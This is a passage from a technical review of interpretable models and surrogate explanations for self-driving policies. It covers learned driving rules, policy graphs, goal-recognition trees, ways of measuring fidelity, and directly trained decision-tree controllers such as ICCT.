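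The learnable logic structure learns a rule by choosing among these operators in layers. A temporal layer applies G, F or neither to each predicate. A propositional layer forms every possible pair of predicates, with or without a NOT on each, and joins the two with AND or OR. An aggregation layer joins all the pairs. During training, each choice is a weighted blend of the options, so gradient descent can adjust the weights. Afterwards, the software keeps the option with the largest weight for each choice and simplifies the formula into rules that link conditions to required actions. The readable rules therefore approximate the trained structure, and the two may rank trajectories differently where competing options had similar weights.

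Three of the learned rules are that the car must stay within the drivable area, that the ride must be comfortable if the time to collision stays safe, and that a trajectory may break the speed limit only if it includes overtaking. The comfort rule allows the car to brake hard when a collision threatens. Unlike the lines of a rule list, each of these rules can be understood without the others.

The rules still need careful reading. A proof in the paper joins "if A, then stop" and "if B, then stop" with AND and concludes "if A and B, then stop". The correct result is "if A or B, then stop", which applies in many more situations. Joining the two statements with OR would have given the intended rule, "if A and B, then stop".

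A harder problem is that the recordings contain only good driving. A learner that only has to score every recorded drive highly can use a formula that is always true, such as "comfortable or not comfortable", which never rejects a bad trajectory. Xiong and colleagues therefore apply two kinds of pressure during training. One tightens the thresholds slightly at each step, for example by raising the required distance from 1 metre towards 2. The other favours AND over OR, so that "in lane or at a safe distance" tends to become "in lane and at a safe distance". In ten runs on car-following scenes, all the learned rules were trivial when either pressure was switched off, and none were trivial at the strengths they chose. The learned comfort thresholds were close to those from a separate user study, though slightly stricter in all four directions. How strict a rule becomes must depend partly on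 the strength of the pressure, because no recording shows where bad driving begins.

The researchers then ran closed-loop tests, in which the system drives in simulation and its choices affect what it meets next. The rules chose among 15 trajectories, and the score, from 0 to 1, combined safety, compliance with traffic rules, progress and comfort. With other vehicles following their recorded paths, the learned rules scored 0.92, rules written by experts 0.90 and a neural scoring network 0.79. With other vehicles reacting to the car, the scores were 0.93, 0.91 and 0.81. The learned rules clearly outperformed the neural network, but their lead over the expert rules was small and uneven. Near pedestrians and cyclists, they scored 0.93 to the expert rules' 0.87 in recorded traffic, but 0.87 to 0.89 in reactive traffic. The system also received the true paths of other vehicles for the next four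 seconds, which a real car would have to predict.

Rules like these can explain why the car preferred one trajectory to fourteen others, but not why the planner proposed those fifteen. The full set has 124 rules, so most people would have to look only at the few that a rejected trajectory broke.

### Rules that tell robotaxis from human drivers

In *SVBRD-LLM*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a language model to look for rules that distinguish Waymo's robotaxis from human-driven cars. They recorded more than 1,500 hours of video with a roadside camera at one intersection in Austin, Texas. About 15 hours showed a recognizable Waymo car, and the study's 10,913 video segments came from those hours.

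Software turned the video into tracks with positions, speeds and accelerations. The researchers gave GPT-5 examples of both kinds of vehicle only as numbers, and it compared them and proposed rules. The paper gives the initial number of rules as 26 in some places and 35 in another. The researchers tested each rule on separate data and returned the failures to GPT-5, which adjusted thresholds or added conditions such as "only in uncongested traffic". After two rounds, 20 rules remained. The table shows some of them, with the accuracy of each when used alone. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, and headway is the time gap to the vehicle ahead.

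| Sign of an automated vehicle | Waymo | Human drivers | Accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not rush yellow or red lights | Conservative | Aggressive | 79% |
| Jerk varies by less than 0.80 m/s³ | 0.65 | 1.25 | 77% |
| Brakes hard at most once per trip | 0.3 times | 2.1 times | 76% |
| Slows by 0.40–0.70 m/s² before a lane change | 0.52 | 0.14 | 74% |
| Headway above 2.5 seconds | 3.1 | 1.8 | 70% |
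| Wanders little within its lane | Stable | Variable | 61% |

Using all the rules together, GPT-5 classified 90.0% of the test segments correctly and missed 2% of the Waymo cars. A neural network trained on the tracks reached 91.5% accuracy, and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, reached 88.2%. The reported accuracy, recall and F1-score imply that about 71% of the test segments showed a Waymo car, so always answering "automated" would have been correct for that share of them. Eleven of the 20 rules are less accurate than that on their own.

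Another weakness of the most accurate rule is that Li and colleagues had to infer the colour of the traffic lights from the vehicles, because the camera did not capture it. The software took a light to be green if the leading car drove over the stop line at speed. A driver who ran a red light could therefore be recorded as passing a green one, even though the study treats running lights as a sign of a human driver.

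These rules map a few seconds of motion to a type of vehicle, so even perfect ones would not describe Waymo's driving policy, which maps situations to actions. Low jerk helps identify a Waymo car but doesn't predict when the car will brake. Stopping for pedestrians is central to the policy, but it wouldn't help identify the car if human drivers at that intersection stopped equally often. The thresholds also depend on the comparison group. In a city with calmer drivers, the best headway threshold might be different even if Waymo's software were the same.

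### Graphs of what the car does next

A policy graph comes closer to describing a policy. *Policy Graphs and Theory of Mind for Explainable Autonomous Driving* (Montese, 2024) defines it as a directed graph in which each node is a described state, such as "medium speed, crosswalk ahead, pedestrian ahead", and each edge is an action that leads to another state. The probability of an action is the fraction of times the vehicle took it in that state. If a vehicle was in a state 40 times and braked 30 times, then P(brake | state) = 0.75. A greedy version keeps only the most common action in each state, and a stochastic version keeps them all. Like other surrogates, both need only recorded states and actions.

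*Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs* (Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues, 2025) later built such a graph from 830 scenes, each about 20 seconds long, in the driving dataset nuScenes. It describes states with eleven features and adds purposes, called desires. A desire consists of a set of states and the actions that would fulfil it there. For "let a pedestrian cross at a crosswalk", the states are those in which the car is moving with a crosswalk and a pedestrian ahead, and the actions are braking and stopping.

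The intention to fulfil a desire is the total probability of all paths through the graph that lead from the present state to its fulfilment. Suppose the car can fulfil a desire only by braking when there is a pedestrian at a crosswalk. If it has a 60% chance of reaching that state and brakes there 90% of the time, the intention is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. Montese and colleagues attribute an intention when this value passes 0.5. An intention in this sense is a forecast from past behaviour and need not correspond to anything inside the controller.

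They could attribute at least one intention 75.7% of the time, and expected 92.0% of the attributed intentions to be fulfilled. Much of this comes from lane keeping. A car aligned with its lane fulfils that intention by going straight, accelerating or braking, and it can hardly do anything else there. The intention to let a pedestrian cross at a crosswalk appeared only 1.0% of the time, and they expected 83.6% of those intentions to be fulfilled.

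The results depend heavily on what the data and the desires leave out. The nuScenes maps don't include the colour of traffic lights, so the researchers treated every light as red, and a car that drove through on green counted as failing to stop. "Ignoring a stop sign" was the most common unsafe intention, at 3.2%, but its definition covers any action near the sign other than braking or stopping. A car that holds its speed for a moment and then brakes would therefore fulfil it too. At night, the graph showed no intentions about stop signs, perhaps only because the night scenes came from areas without them.

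The problem is especially clear in one scene, where another vehicle cuts in without signalling and the car brakes. The method's explanation is that braking furthers a lane change to the left, with a 20% chance of raising that intention by 0.008. The obvious reason, avoiding a collision, was missing from the list of desires. Montese and colleagues acknowledge this and plan to extend the list, but the method's explanations will always be limited to purposes that somebody wrote down.

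### Guessing where another driver is going

A self-driving car also has to interpret other vehicles, and trees can make its guesses readable. Brewitt, Gyevnar and colleagues (2021), in *GRIT*, trained trees on drone recordings of three German junctions and a roundabout. For each exit a vehicle could take, a tree estimates how well the vehicle's behaviour fits that goal. Bayes' rule then combines this likelihood L with the prior probability P(g), which reflects how often vehicles chose the goal in the training data:

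P(g | x) = L(x | g) · P(g) / Σ L(x | g′) · P(g′)

Here x is the set of observed features, and the sum runs over all possible goals. Each tree starts with a likelihood of 0.5 and multiplies it by a weight at every branch. In one example, a vehicle is in the correct lane for going straight on (weight 1.97) but is angled to the left (weight 0.30), so the likelihood of going straight on is about 0.29. Readers can see both reasons in the calculation.

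Small trees also allow proofs. Brewitt and colleagues translated theirs into logic and had a solver search for any combination of features that would break a stated property. If the solver proves that none exists, the property always holds. In 43 of the 47 trees, being in the correct lane for a goal never lowered that goal's likelihood, all else being equal. For a junction with two possible goals, the solver also proved that a vehicle in the lane for going straight on always has more than a 20% probability of doing so.

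The solver found a counterexample to the researchers' expectation that a vehicle in the straight-on lane would be most likely to go straight on. The vehicle was 78 metres from the straight-on goal, angled slightly left and slowing down. Its likelihoods were 0.05 for straight on and 0.92 for left, and the final probabilities were 0.20 and 0.80. The gap narrowed because most vehicles in the training data went straight on, so the explanation has to include the prior as well as the path through the tree.

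*Verifiable Goal Recognition for Autonomous Driving with Occlusions* (2022) extends the method to scenes where buildings or vehicles block the view. Its system, OGRIT, has one tree for each type of goal, such as leaving a roundabout, and uses that tree at every location. A tree may test the speed of an oncoming vehicle only after checking that the car can see the area where one might be. Because greedy tree building can miss such a pair of tests, the algorithm looks one step ahead and evaluates the two together. The solver proved, for a junction with two possible goals, that the model's certainty never increases when the view of oncoming traffic is blocked.

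In both studies an LSTM, a neural network that tracks sequences over time, was more accurate overall than the trees, though GRIT came close at two of the four locations. The trees can explain why the automated car predicts a turn, as in "likely to turn left, because it is angled left", but not why the other driver turns.

### Describing a policy and prescribing one

Some rules describe what a policy does, and others prescribe what it should do. For example, a car might not brake at 8 metres even though a rule says it "brakes when the gap is under 10 metres". The error is in the surrogate if the rule is part of a surrogate describing the policy, and in the car's driving if the rule is a safety requirement.

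Rulebooks are prescriptive. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) developed them for nuTonomy's self-driving cars in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. Each rule is a function that measures how badly an outcome violates a standard. A rule for a 45 km/h speed limit could measure how long the car spends above the limit. A rule against harming people could measure the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid a collision would at least slow down as much as possible.

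The rules have priorities. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more, there is a higher-ranking rule that y violates more. For example, if a car must either hit an obstacle or cross a double line, it should cross the line because avoiding collisions ranks higher. A rule list is also ordered, but the first rule that applies determines its output. In a fully ranked rulebook, lower rules decide between outcomes that tie on the higher ones. Censi and colleagues also allow rules to remain unranked relative to each other. If this is true of keeping clear of an obstacle and staying in lane, the car may either pass closely within its lane or cross the line to leave more room.

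A rulebook can measure how far a recorded drive departed from the standard it sets, whatever kind of policy was driving, but it can't show why the policy departed from that standard.

In *AUTO-DISCERN*, Kothawade, Khandelwal and colleagues (2021) wrote 35 rules that they believe human drivers use, and a logic program applies them to make the driving decisions. One rule brakes the car for an object in its lane within stopping distance. Another moves the car to the left lane if that lane is clear and an obstacle other than a vehicle blocks its own. The rules are defaults with exceptions, so, as with a rule list, a reader can't tell from the default alone when it applies. For each decision, the program also produces a trace of the rules and facts that led to it.

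Because the program is interpretable by design, the trace is an accurate account of its choice. Kothawade and colleagues also argue that its decisions will always be correct if the rules and inputs are correct. That is a demanding condition, because in their design neural networks identify the objects and lanes, and the trace doesn't show how.

A learned rule that describes how people drive can also be used, unchanged, to prescribe how a planner should drive. The rule that a speeding trajectory must include overtaking was learned from recordings of human drivers and may describe them fairly accurately. But when a planner uses it to score trajectories, the rule permits speeding while overtaking, which traffic law in many places prohibits.

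## How is the fidelity of a surrogate measured?

A rule that describes a policy is wrong wherever the policy does something else. The most common measure of a surrogate's fidelity is therefore agreement, the share of situations in which it chooses the same action as the policy. If π is the policy, π̂ the surrogate and D a distribution over states, then

agreement = P(π̂(s) = π(s)), for a state s drawn at random from D

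The distribution D specifies which states count and how often each occurs. In practice, researchers collect a sample of states, feed each one to both the policy and the surrogate, and count how often the two choose the same action. If they do so in 970 of 1,000 states, the agreement is 97%.

A high fidelity score may mean very little. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) copied game-playing networks into decision trees and regression formulas. One of the networks, trained to play *Ms. Pac-Man*, took the same action in all 173,506 recorded states, so a tree with a single leaf agreed with it every time. Qian and colleagues rightly disregard this result.

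### When the important action is rare

High agreement is easy to reach because most driving is uneventful. Suppose a policy brakes hard in 2% of time steps. A surrogate that never brakes hard but otherwise copies the policy exactly agrees with it 98% of the time, yet misses every emergency. A second surrogate brakes hard whenever the policy does, but also in another 3% of time steps. It agrees with the policy only 97% of the time, so it ranks below the first on agreement.

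Recall and precision show the difference between the two surrogates. Recall is the share of the policy's hard-braking steps in which the surrogate also brakes hard. It is 0% for the surrogate that never brakes hard and 100% for the overcautious one. Precision is the share of the surrogate's hard-braking steps in which the policy also brakes hard. It is 40% for the overcautious surrogate.

Cohen's kappa gives a single number by allowing for the agreement that would arise by chance:

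κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement expected if each model braked hard equally often but at random steps. For the surrogate that never brakes hard, chance agreement is 0.98, so κ is 0. For the overcautious one, it is 0.02 × 0.05 + 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.932, and κ is about 0.56. *Commit2Drive* (2026) uses κ to check whether the decisions a driving VLA states in words match the trajectories it plans.

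Kappa corrects for how rare an action is, but it does not account for how serious a mistake is. Missing an emergency stop for a child counts no more than missing one for a plastic bag. Researchers can weight each state by how serious a wrong action would be, as VIPER does in training, or report agreement in emergencies separately. Separate reporting requires enough emergencies. If a surrogate matches the policy in all 50 recorded emergencies, its true rate of disagreement in emergencies could still be nearly 6%, since a surrogate with that rate would match the policy in all 50 about one time in twenty.

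### Continuous actions

When the action is a steering angle or an acceleration, two models almost never output exactly the same number. Researchers then report the average size of the difference, or the proportion of variance explained, R²:

R² = 1 − Σ(aᵢ − âᵢ)² / Σ(aᵢ − ā)²

Here aᵢ is the policy's action in state i, âᵢ is the surrogate's, and ā is the policy's average action. An R² of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means the surrogate does no better than always outputting ā.

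These measures can lead to different conclusions about the same surrogate. Suppose the policy brakes at 6 m/s² in 2% of steps and otherwise not at all. A surrogate that never brakes has an average error of only 0.12 m/s², but its R² is about −0.02, which shows that it has learned nothing about braking. But because R² squares the deviations, a few sharp turns can account for most of the variance in steering, and a surrogate that gets those turns right can score highly while steering slightly wrong on every straight road.

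*DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a neural model to imitate both an agent and its surroundings, in order to predict which test scenarios the agent would fail. The model is not interpretable, but measuring its fidelity poses the same problem, and the paper evaluated its predictions of states as well as actions. The model reproduced the actions of a parking agent with an R² of 0.82, and those of an agent that drives from camera images with an R² of 0.64. After 30 simulated steps, its error in predicting the state was 0.62 standardized units for parking and 0.55 for camera-based driving. Predicting the average course of the training episodes would have given errors of 0.91 and 0.60, so the model was only slightly better than this baseline for the camera-based agent.

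In that task, the simulated car also sometimes kept driving past the point where the real one had crashed. Xu and colleagues consider the model good enough because they use it only to rank scenarios before running the most promising ones in a proper simulator. Using the model to explain a crash would require much higher fidelity.

### Which states?

Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?*, distinguishes a surrogate's agreement with the policy on the states the policy visits, on the states the surrogate visits when it is in control, and on states someone selects as interesting, such as dangerous ones. The same surrogate can score very differently on the three.

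A paper can correctly report different fidelities for the same surrogate, depending on which states it uses to measure agreement. For example, a surrogate might agree with the policy in 99% of states in open traffic and in 60% of states with another road user close by. If the policy keeps its distance, so that only 5% of its states have another road user close by, agreement across all its states is 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.60, or about 97%. If the surrogate follows other cars more closely when it drives, and spends 20% of its time near them, agreement across its own states is about 91%. On a test set of only close encounters, agreement is 60%.

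To explain a policy, Bewley uses the states that the policy itself visits as the default, since those are the ones in which it will act. The states that the surrogate visits matter if the surrogate is going to drive, which is why DAgger and VIPER collect them. Measuring fidelity in emergencies requires a set of emergencies, and a competent policy encounters few in ordinary driving. Engineers can construct more in simulation, but the policy may never get into some of them. Agreement between the surrogate and the policy in those situations describes behaviour that won't occur on the road.

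The effect also appears in experiments. *xSRL* (2024), which explains reinforcement learning agents, reports that the match between its explanations and one agent's actions fell to 42.8% when the agent was under adversarial attack. Driving scores also depend on the choice of scenes. In *Learning to Explain While Planning*, Ye, Lv and colleagues (2026) list one planner's scores as 82.7 on a general set of nuPlan scenes and 68.9 on a hard set.

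To measure agreement, researchers also have to give both models the same state each time. Bewley criticises a study that let a car-following controller and its rule-based copy drive separately and compared their actions at each moment. Small differences gradually put the two cars in different positions, and from then on the study was comparing actions taken in different situations.

### A small error rate over a long drive

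A surrogate that agrees with the policy on 99% of decisions will probably still disagree with it at some point in a drive, because a drive consists of many decisions. If the surrogate disagrees with probability ε at each step, independently of other steps, the chance of T steps without any disagreement is (1 − ε)ᵀ. For ε = 0.01 and T = 100, this is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

The policy in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) makes 20 decisions per second in the CARLA simulator, or 100 in five seconds and 72,000 in an hour. A surrogate that disagrees with the policy on 1% of decisions would disagree 720 times an hour. For an even chance of an hour without any disagreements, the rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000.

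The independence assumption holds poorly in driving. A traffic scene changes little in a twentieth of a second, so a surrogate that is wrong in one step will probably be wrong in the next. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) makes the same point about perception, that errors in estimating distance should be positively correlated when they are close together in time. If the same 1% of disagreements comes in runs of ten steps, about 90% of 100-step stretches contain none, instead of the 37% expected under independence. The 72,000 decisions of one hour therefore amount to far fewer than 72,000 independent tests, and a fidelity score from a handful of drives is less certain than the number of frames suggests.

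Runs of errors are less frequent than single errors but more dangerous. Twenty missed braking steps spread over twenty stops delay each stop by a twentieth of a second. If they come in a row, they delay one stop by a second, and a car at 15 metres per second travels 15 metres in that time. In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a simulated car followed another whose position it sometimes failed to detect. Above a detection frequency of about 75%, more frequent detection no longer reduced collisions, while the length of the gaps in detection had a much larger effect. These gaps in perception matter because the car keeps moving during them, and the same is true of a run of surrogate errors.

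When the surrogate drives, covariate shift can also make further disagreements more likely. The 37% figure may therefore be too low, because errors cluster, or too high, because one error can lead to others. The calculation shows how quickly small error rates add up, but it can't replace a closed-loop test.

Most disagreements do no harm, as the trees in the traffic simulator showed. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) accounts for this in perception errors by multiplying their rate by the probability that the car is in a situation where such an error is dangerous. The inverse of this failure rate is the mean time between failures. At 720 disagreements an hour, if one in 10,000 led to a failure, there would be 0.072 failures an hour, or one about every 14 hours. But the multiplication assumes that errors are no more common in dangerous situations than elsewhere. A surrogate's training data contains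 few dangerous situations, so the surrogate is likely to be worse at them, and the true time between failures would probably be shorter.

Measuring the dependence directly is difficult because failures are rare, as *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out. One of its examples is a lane-keeping system that drove for 2,000 hours without a failure. If every failure rate is equally plausible before the test, the expected rate afterwards is still one failure per 2,000 hours.

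### Agreement and good driving

When researchers test a surrogate in closed loop, they may count collisions, calculate the time between failures, or compare the surrogate's average total reward with the policy's. They may also measure smoothness, for example by how abruptly acceleration changes.

An agreement test is open-loop, because neither model's choice affects which state comes next. There is good evidence that open-loop results predict closed-loop driving imperfectly, though it comes from comparing driving models with recorded human drivers, not surrogates with policies. In *DriveE2E* (2025), the model VAD came closest to the recorded paths, but UniAD drove best in closed loop. AD-MLP was the worst at both. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares eight methods on an open-loop and a closed-loop benchmark. The overall scores had a rank correlation of 0.90,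 although some methods changed places. The open-loop collision score, which seems the most relevant to safety, had a correlation of only 0.45 with closed-loop driving.

Guan and colleagues give several reasons for such gaps, two of which apply directly to surrogates. Open-loop tests evaluate a model in states that another driver reached, and they often penalize valid alternatives. For example, if the policy passes a parked van one second earlier than the surrogate does, their actions differ for a second even though both may be driving well.

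Differences in driving behavior can cancel out in a total score. Ye and colleagues trained an existing planner further on a set of driving rules. On the general nuPlan scenes, the new version scored 81.4 overall and the original 82.7, but the new version was better at avoiding collisions and worse at making progress. A surrogate whose total reward matches the policy's may likewise be more careful and slower than the policy.

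Qian and colleagues' results on a moon-landing task show that a surrogate can agree with a network often and still perform very differently. A decision tree agreed with one of the networks in 78.0% of states but earned only 45.6% of the network's reward. Logistic regression, which calculates a probability for each action from a weighted sum of the features, agreed in 73.0% of states and earned 198.4% of the network's reward. Qian and colleagues conclude that reward should be the main measure and fidelity a secondary one. That makes sense for choosing a controller, but fidelity should come first when the goal is to explain the network, because a surrogate that lands safely where the network crashes hides a fault that the explanation should reveal.

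Bewley argues that researchers have to choose between the two aims, and names several papers that train a surrogate for one and evaluate it for the other. In one of them, a tree trained to agree with a network that plays a *Mario* game earned about 30% less reward than the network, and making the tree deeper did not help. Another is Bewley's own traffic-simulator study, whose largest trees matched more than 99.9% of the actions in a test set but crashed about twice as often as the medium-sized ones.

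A surrogate with high fidelity can also miss what makes a network good. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fitted linear surrogates to networks that predict numerical quantities unrelated to driving. Some surrogates had a high R² against the network but lost the accuracy that set it apart from simpler models. In several cases, they predicted worse than a linear model trained directly on the data. Most of what a network does may be easy to copy, and the small remainder may be the reason for using a network at all. In driving, that remainder could well be how the network handles unusual situations.

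A surrogate that matches the policy's driving may do so for different reasons. Suppose the policy stops at a junction because the light is red, and the surrogate stops because the car ahead has stopped. As long as there is a queue at every red light, the two agree perfectly and have the same collisions and reward. The surrogate will fail to stop at the first red light with no car ahead. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) similarly reports that agreement on predictions does not imply that two language models rely on the same parts of the input.

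### A copy that succeeds by moving differently

Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, examined movement as well as success. They studied a standard exercise in control theory, keeping a pole upright on a cart by pushing the cart left or right, rather than driving. A neural network learned to do this with finely graded forces, and they copied the network into a decision tree of depth seven.

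The method is "physics-aware" because of one feature that they added for the tree to test:

urgency = θ + K · ω

Here θ is the pole's angle, ω is how fast that angle is changing, and K is a constant. A pole that leans slightly but is falling fast can be as urgent as one that leans a lot and is still. An ordinary tree tests one quantity at a time, so it needs many steps to approximate this combination, while a single test on urgency captures it. They also added random noise to the network's actions while recording, so that the data would include recoveries from near-falls.

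Both the tree and the network kept the pole up for the full 1,000 steps in all 50 test episodes. The reward is one point for each step that the pole stays up, so both had perfect scores on success rate and reward, even though they moved the pole quite differently. The network held the pole nearly still, with smooth forces. The tree, which can output only a limited number of force levels, made the pole swing back and forth between two angles, a pattern called a limit cycle. It also switched the direction of the force rapidly. Engineers call this chattering, and it would wear out real machinery.

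A passenger would immediately notice the difference between smooth and chattering control, so such checks would be useful in a driving study. The paper is a weaker example of how to report fidelity. It names mean squared error and R² as its measures but gives no value for either, only a plot and a statement that the correlation is strong. It reports a swing of about 0.5 radians to either side, but an episode ends when the angle passes 0.209 radians, so one of these figures must be wrong. It also describes the tree's stability as mathematically proved, but the evidence is a set of simulated runs.

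### What papers report

There seems to be no count of how many papers on explaining driving policies report fidelity. The review by Kuznietsov and colleagues has a table of ten surrogate studies that lists where each was tested and whether it included a user study (four did), but has no column for the surrogate's agreement with the original model. Six of the ten mainly rank inputs by importance, and agreement is not the obvious measure for those. For explainable AI in general, *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) cites a survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, a third of which offered only anecdotal evidence for their explanations.

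User studies don't measure fidelity. Qian and colleagues asked 50 people to work out which action a decision tree would choose, and counted an answer as correct if it matched the tree. This tests whether people can read the tree, and the result would be the same even if the tree described the network badly.

Papers that do report "fidelity" may mean different things by it. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a common test in which researchers remove the features or states that an explanation marks as critical and measure how much worse the agent performs. A larger drop counts as higher fidelity. This test involves no surrogate, so its result isn't comparable with an agreement rate. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) measures whether an explanation helps an evaluator predict what a model will do in new states. It derives those states from the explanation's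 claims, so an explanation that makes one safe claim can score well. The paper therefore also rates how informative each explanation is.

Ye and colleagues are among those who report agreement for a driving planner. They trained an additional part of the network to estimate how strongly each of six rules, such as avoiding collisions or keeping to the speed limit, bears on the planned trajectory. They then compared these estimates with a slower calculation of how sensitive each rule's violation score is to changes in the trajectory. They measured how well the two rankings of the rules matched, how large the errors were, and how often the same rule ranked first in both. Good agreement means that the estimates closely approximate the slower calculation, but not that the planner chose the trajectory because of those rules.

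A claim about a surrogate's fidelity should state at least:

- what the surrogate is supposed to match (actions, trajectories or something else), and which inputs each model received;
- where the test states came from, how many separate drives they cover, and whether the surrogate trained on any of them;
- the score on the chosen measure, next to the score of a trivial surrogate that always picks the most common action;
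- the agreement in rare and dangerous situations, with the number of such situations;
- how far the surrogate's path departs from the policy's in closed loop, reported separately from how well the surrogate drives.

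## Can an interpretable model do the driving itself?

If a decision tree controls the car, nobody has to measure how well it matches the policy, because the tree is the policy in every state, including emergencies that no test set contains. The path through the tree is also causally faithful with respect to the tree's inputs. If the car brakes after the test "gap under 10 metres", a reader can change the gap, hold the other inputs fixed and work out exactly what the car would have done.

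In *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving*, Paleja, Niu and colleagues (2022) argue against explaining neural networks after the fact. They instead propose the Interpretable Continuous Control Tree (ICCT), which learns to drive by reinforcement learning without a neural network as its teacher.

### Training a tree like a network

Gradient training calculates how a tiny change in each of a neural network's parameters would affect the result, then adjusts all the parameters slightly. This doesn't work for an ordinary decision tree. Moving the threshold in "gap under 10 metres" to 10.01 metres leaves the tree's output the same in almost every state, so the gradient is zero. The choice of which feature to test has no gradient, because it can't change by a tiny amount.

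A soft decision node avoids both problems by using all the features at once and giving a probability instead of a yes or no:

y = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(w · x − b)))

Here x is the list of features, w holds a weight for each feature, b is a threshold, and α sets how sharply y rises from 0 to 1. The "yes" branch gets weight y and the "no" branch gets weight 1 − y, so the action blends the outputs of all the leaves. Such a tree can be trained with gradients, but it is about as hard to read as a neural network.

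Earlier researchers trained a soft tree, then hardened it by keeping only the largest weight in each node and turning each probability into a yes or no. Hardening produces a different policy from the trained one. When Paleja and colleagues tried this on a lane-keeping task, the soft tree scored 465 and the hardened version scored −43,526.

An ICCT hardens its nodes every time it chooses an action, during training as well as afterwards:

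1. Each node keeps the weight with the largest absolute value and sets the others to zero.
2. The node answers "yes" if α(wₖxₖ − b) is above zero, where k is the remaining feature, and "no" otherwise.
3. The answers lead to a single leaf.
4. The leaf calculates the action from a small number of features.

In the paper's example, two features have the values 2 and 3, their weights are 2 and 1, and b and α are both 1. The node keeps only the first weight and computes 2 × 2 − 1 = 3. The soft version gives "yes" a probability of 0.95, and the hard version outputs "yes". Dividing b by the weight gives the readable form of the test, "is the first feature above 0.5?"

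Hardening would normally bring back the zero gradient. Paleja and colleagues avoid this with the straight-through trick, which uses the hard answer to choose the action but calculates the gradient as if the node had given the soft one. The gradient is therefore only approximate, but the tree rewarded in training has the same form as the one that drives later.

An ICCT leaf can hold a linear formula instead of a fixed action, so that the action changes smoothly within the leaf, though it can still jump between leaves. The designer decides how many features the formula may use. In a tree for the moon-landing task, one leaf applies when the left leg is off the ground, the horizontal velocity is above −0.07 and the angular velocity is above zero. It sets the main engine to 2.1 × angle + 0.2 and the side engines to 9.8 × angle − 0.5.

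### How well the trees drive

Paleja and colleagues tested ICCTs on six simulated tasks. Two were standard control problems, balancing a pole and landing on the moon. The other four involved driving. In one, the car had to steer along a curving lane. In the other three, it had to smooth traffic on a single-lane ring, a multi-lane ring where it could also change lanes, and a figure-of-eight track where vehicles cross in the middle.

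The paper compares the ICCTs with neural networks of three sizes, hardened soft trees, and trees trained to imitate the largest network using either plain CART or DAgger. The table gives average scores over five training runs for ICCTs with 16 leaves and two features per leaf formula. Higher scores are better, and scores are comparable only within a row.

| Driving task | ICCT | Better copied tree | Average of three networks | Best network |
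|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 459 | 395 | 474 | 478 |
| Single-lane ring | 122 | 123 | 122 | 122 |
| Multi-lane ring | 1,280 | 1,249 | 966 | 1,240 |
| Figure of eight | 1,089 | 1,114 | 1,017 | 1,104 |

The paper's headline gain of up to 33% comes from the multi-lane ring and compares the ICCT with the average of the three networks. Two of those networks did poorly, and their results varied widely between training runs. Against the best network, the gain is about 3%. Copied trees also did slightly better than ICCTs on two of the four driving tasks, so learning without a teacher does not always improve performance. The results do support the more modest claim that, on these tasks, a tree with 15 tests can drive about as well as a network.

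The paper also stresses that ICCTs have 300 to 600 times fewer parameters than the largest networks. But on the multi-lane ring, the best network had only about 16 times as many parameters as the ICCT. In lane keeping, a 127-parameter network outscored the 125-parameter ICCT. That network is much harder to read despite its similar size, so having few parameters does not make a model readable.

A follow-up paper, *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (Paleja, Chen and colleagues, 2023), added simulations of two American highways, I-94 in Michigan and I-280 in California. On I-94, the car had to join from one ramp and leave by another in four-lane traffic. An ICCT with only four leaves had the highest return of all the models and made no unsafe lane changes in ten test drives. Another four-leaf tree, with one feature per formula instead of two, made 30 unsafe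 lane changes, so size alone didn't explain the ICCT's result. The medium-sized network also made no unsafe lane changes, and its return was only slightly lower than the ICCT's. Ten drives are far too few to estimate how often any of these models would crash.

On I-280, a tree with one test and two leaves had a higher return than all three networks. This suggests that the task requires few distinctions when the model is given the right inputs, which here included the lane the car should be in.

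### The best possible small tree

An ICCT may perform worse than another tree of the same size, because gradient training can settle on a poor solution. Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, search for the best tree of a given size and, if the search finishes, prove that no better tree of that size exists.

Their method needs a complete description of the problem: every state, every action, the reward for each, and the probability of each next state. A solver then chooses the test at every node and the action at every leaf so as to maximize

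Σ x(s, a) · r(s, a)

where r(s, a) is the expected reward for action a in state s, and x(s, a) measures how often the policy takes that action there, with later steps counting for less. One set of constraints makes these frequencies consistent with how the states follow one another. Another sets x(s, a) to zero unless the tree chooses a in s.

Vos and Verwer used decision trees of depth 3, which have at most seven tests and eight leaves, as the policies for 13 small problems. In eight of them, a tree small enough to read performed nearly as well as the best policy of any size. One of those eight was a road junction with 361 states, where the policy controls the traffic lights rather than a car.

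The study also shows that a tree too small to copy its teacher's whole strategy may do better with a simpler strategy of its own. In a 12-by-12 grid world with holes to avoid, the directly optimized tree scored 0.68, on a scale where random actions score 0 and the best policy scores 1. A tree of the same depth from VIPER, the extraction method that weights states by their importance, scored 0.19. The teacher often visited the right-hand side of the grid, so VIPER used some of the tree's few tests there, although the tree's own policy never reached that area.

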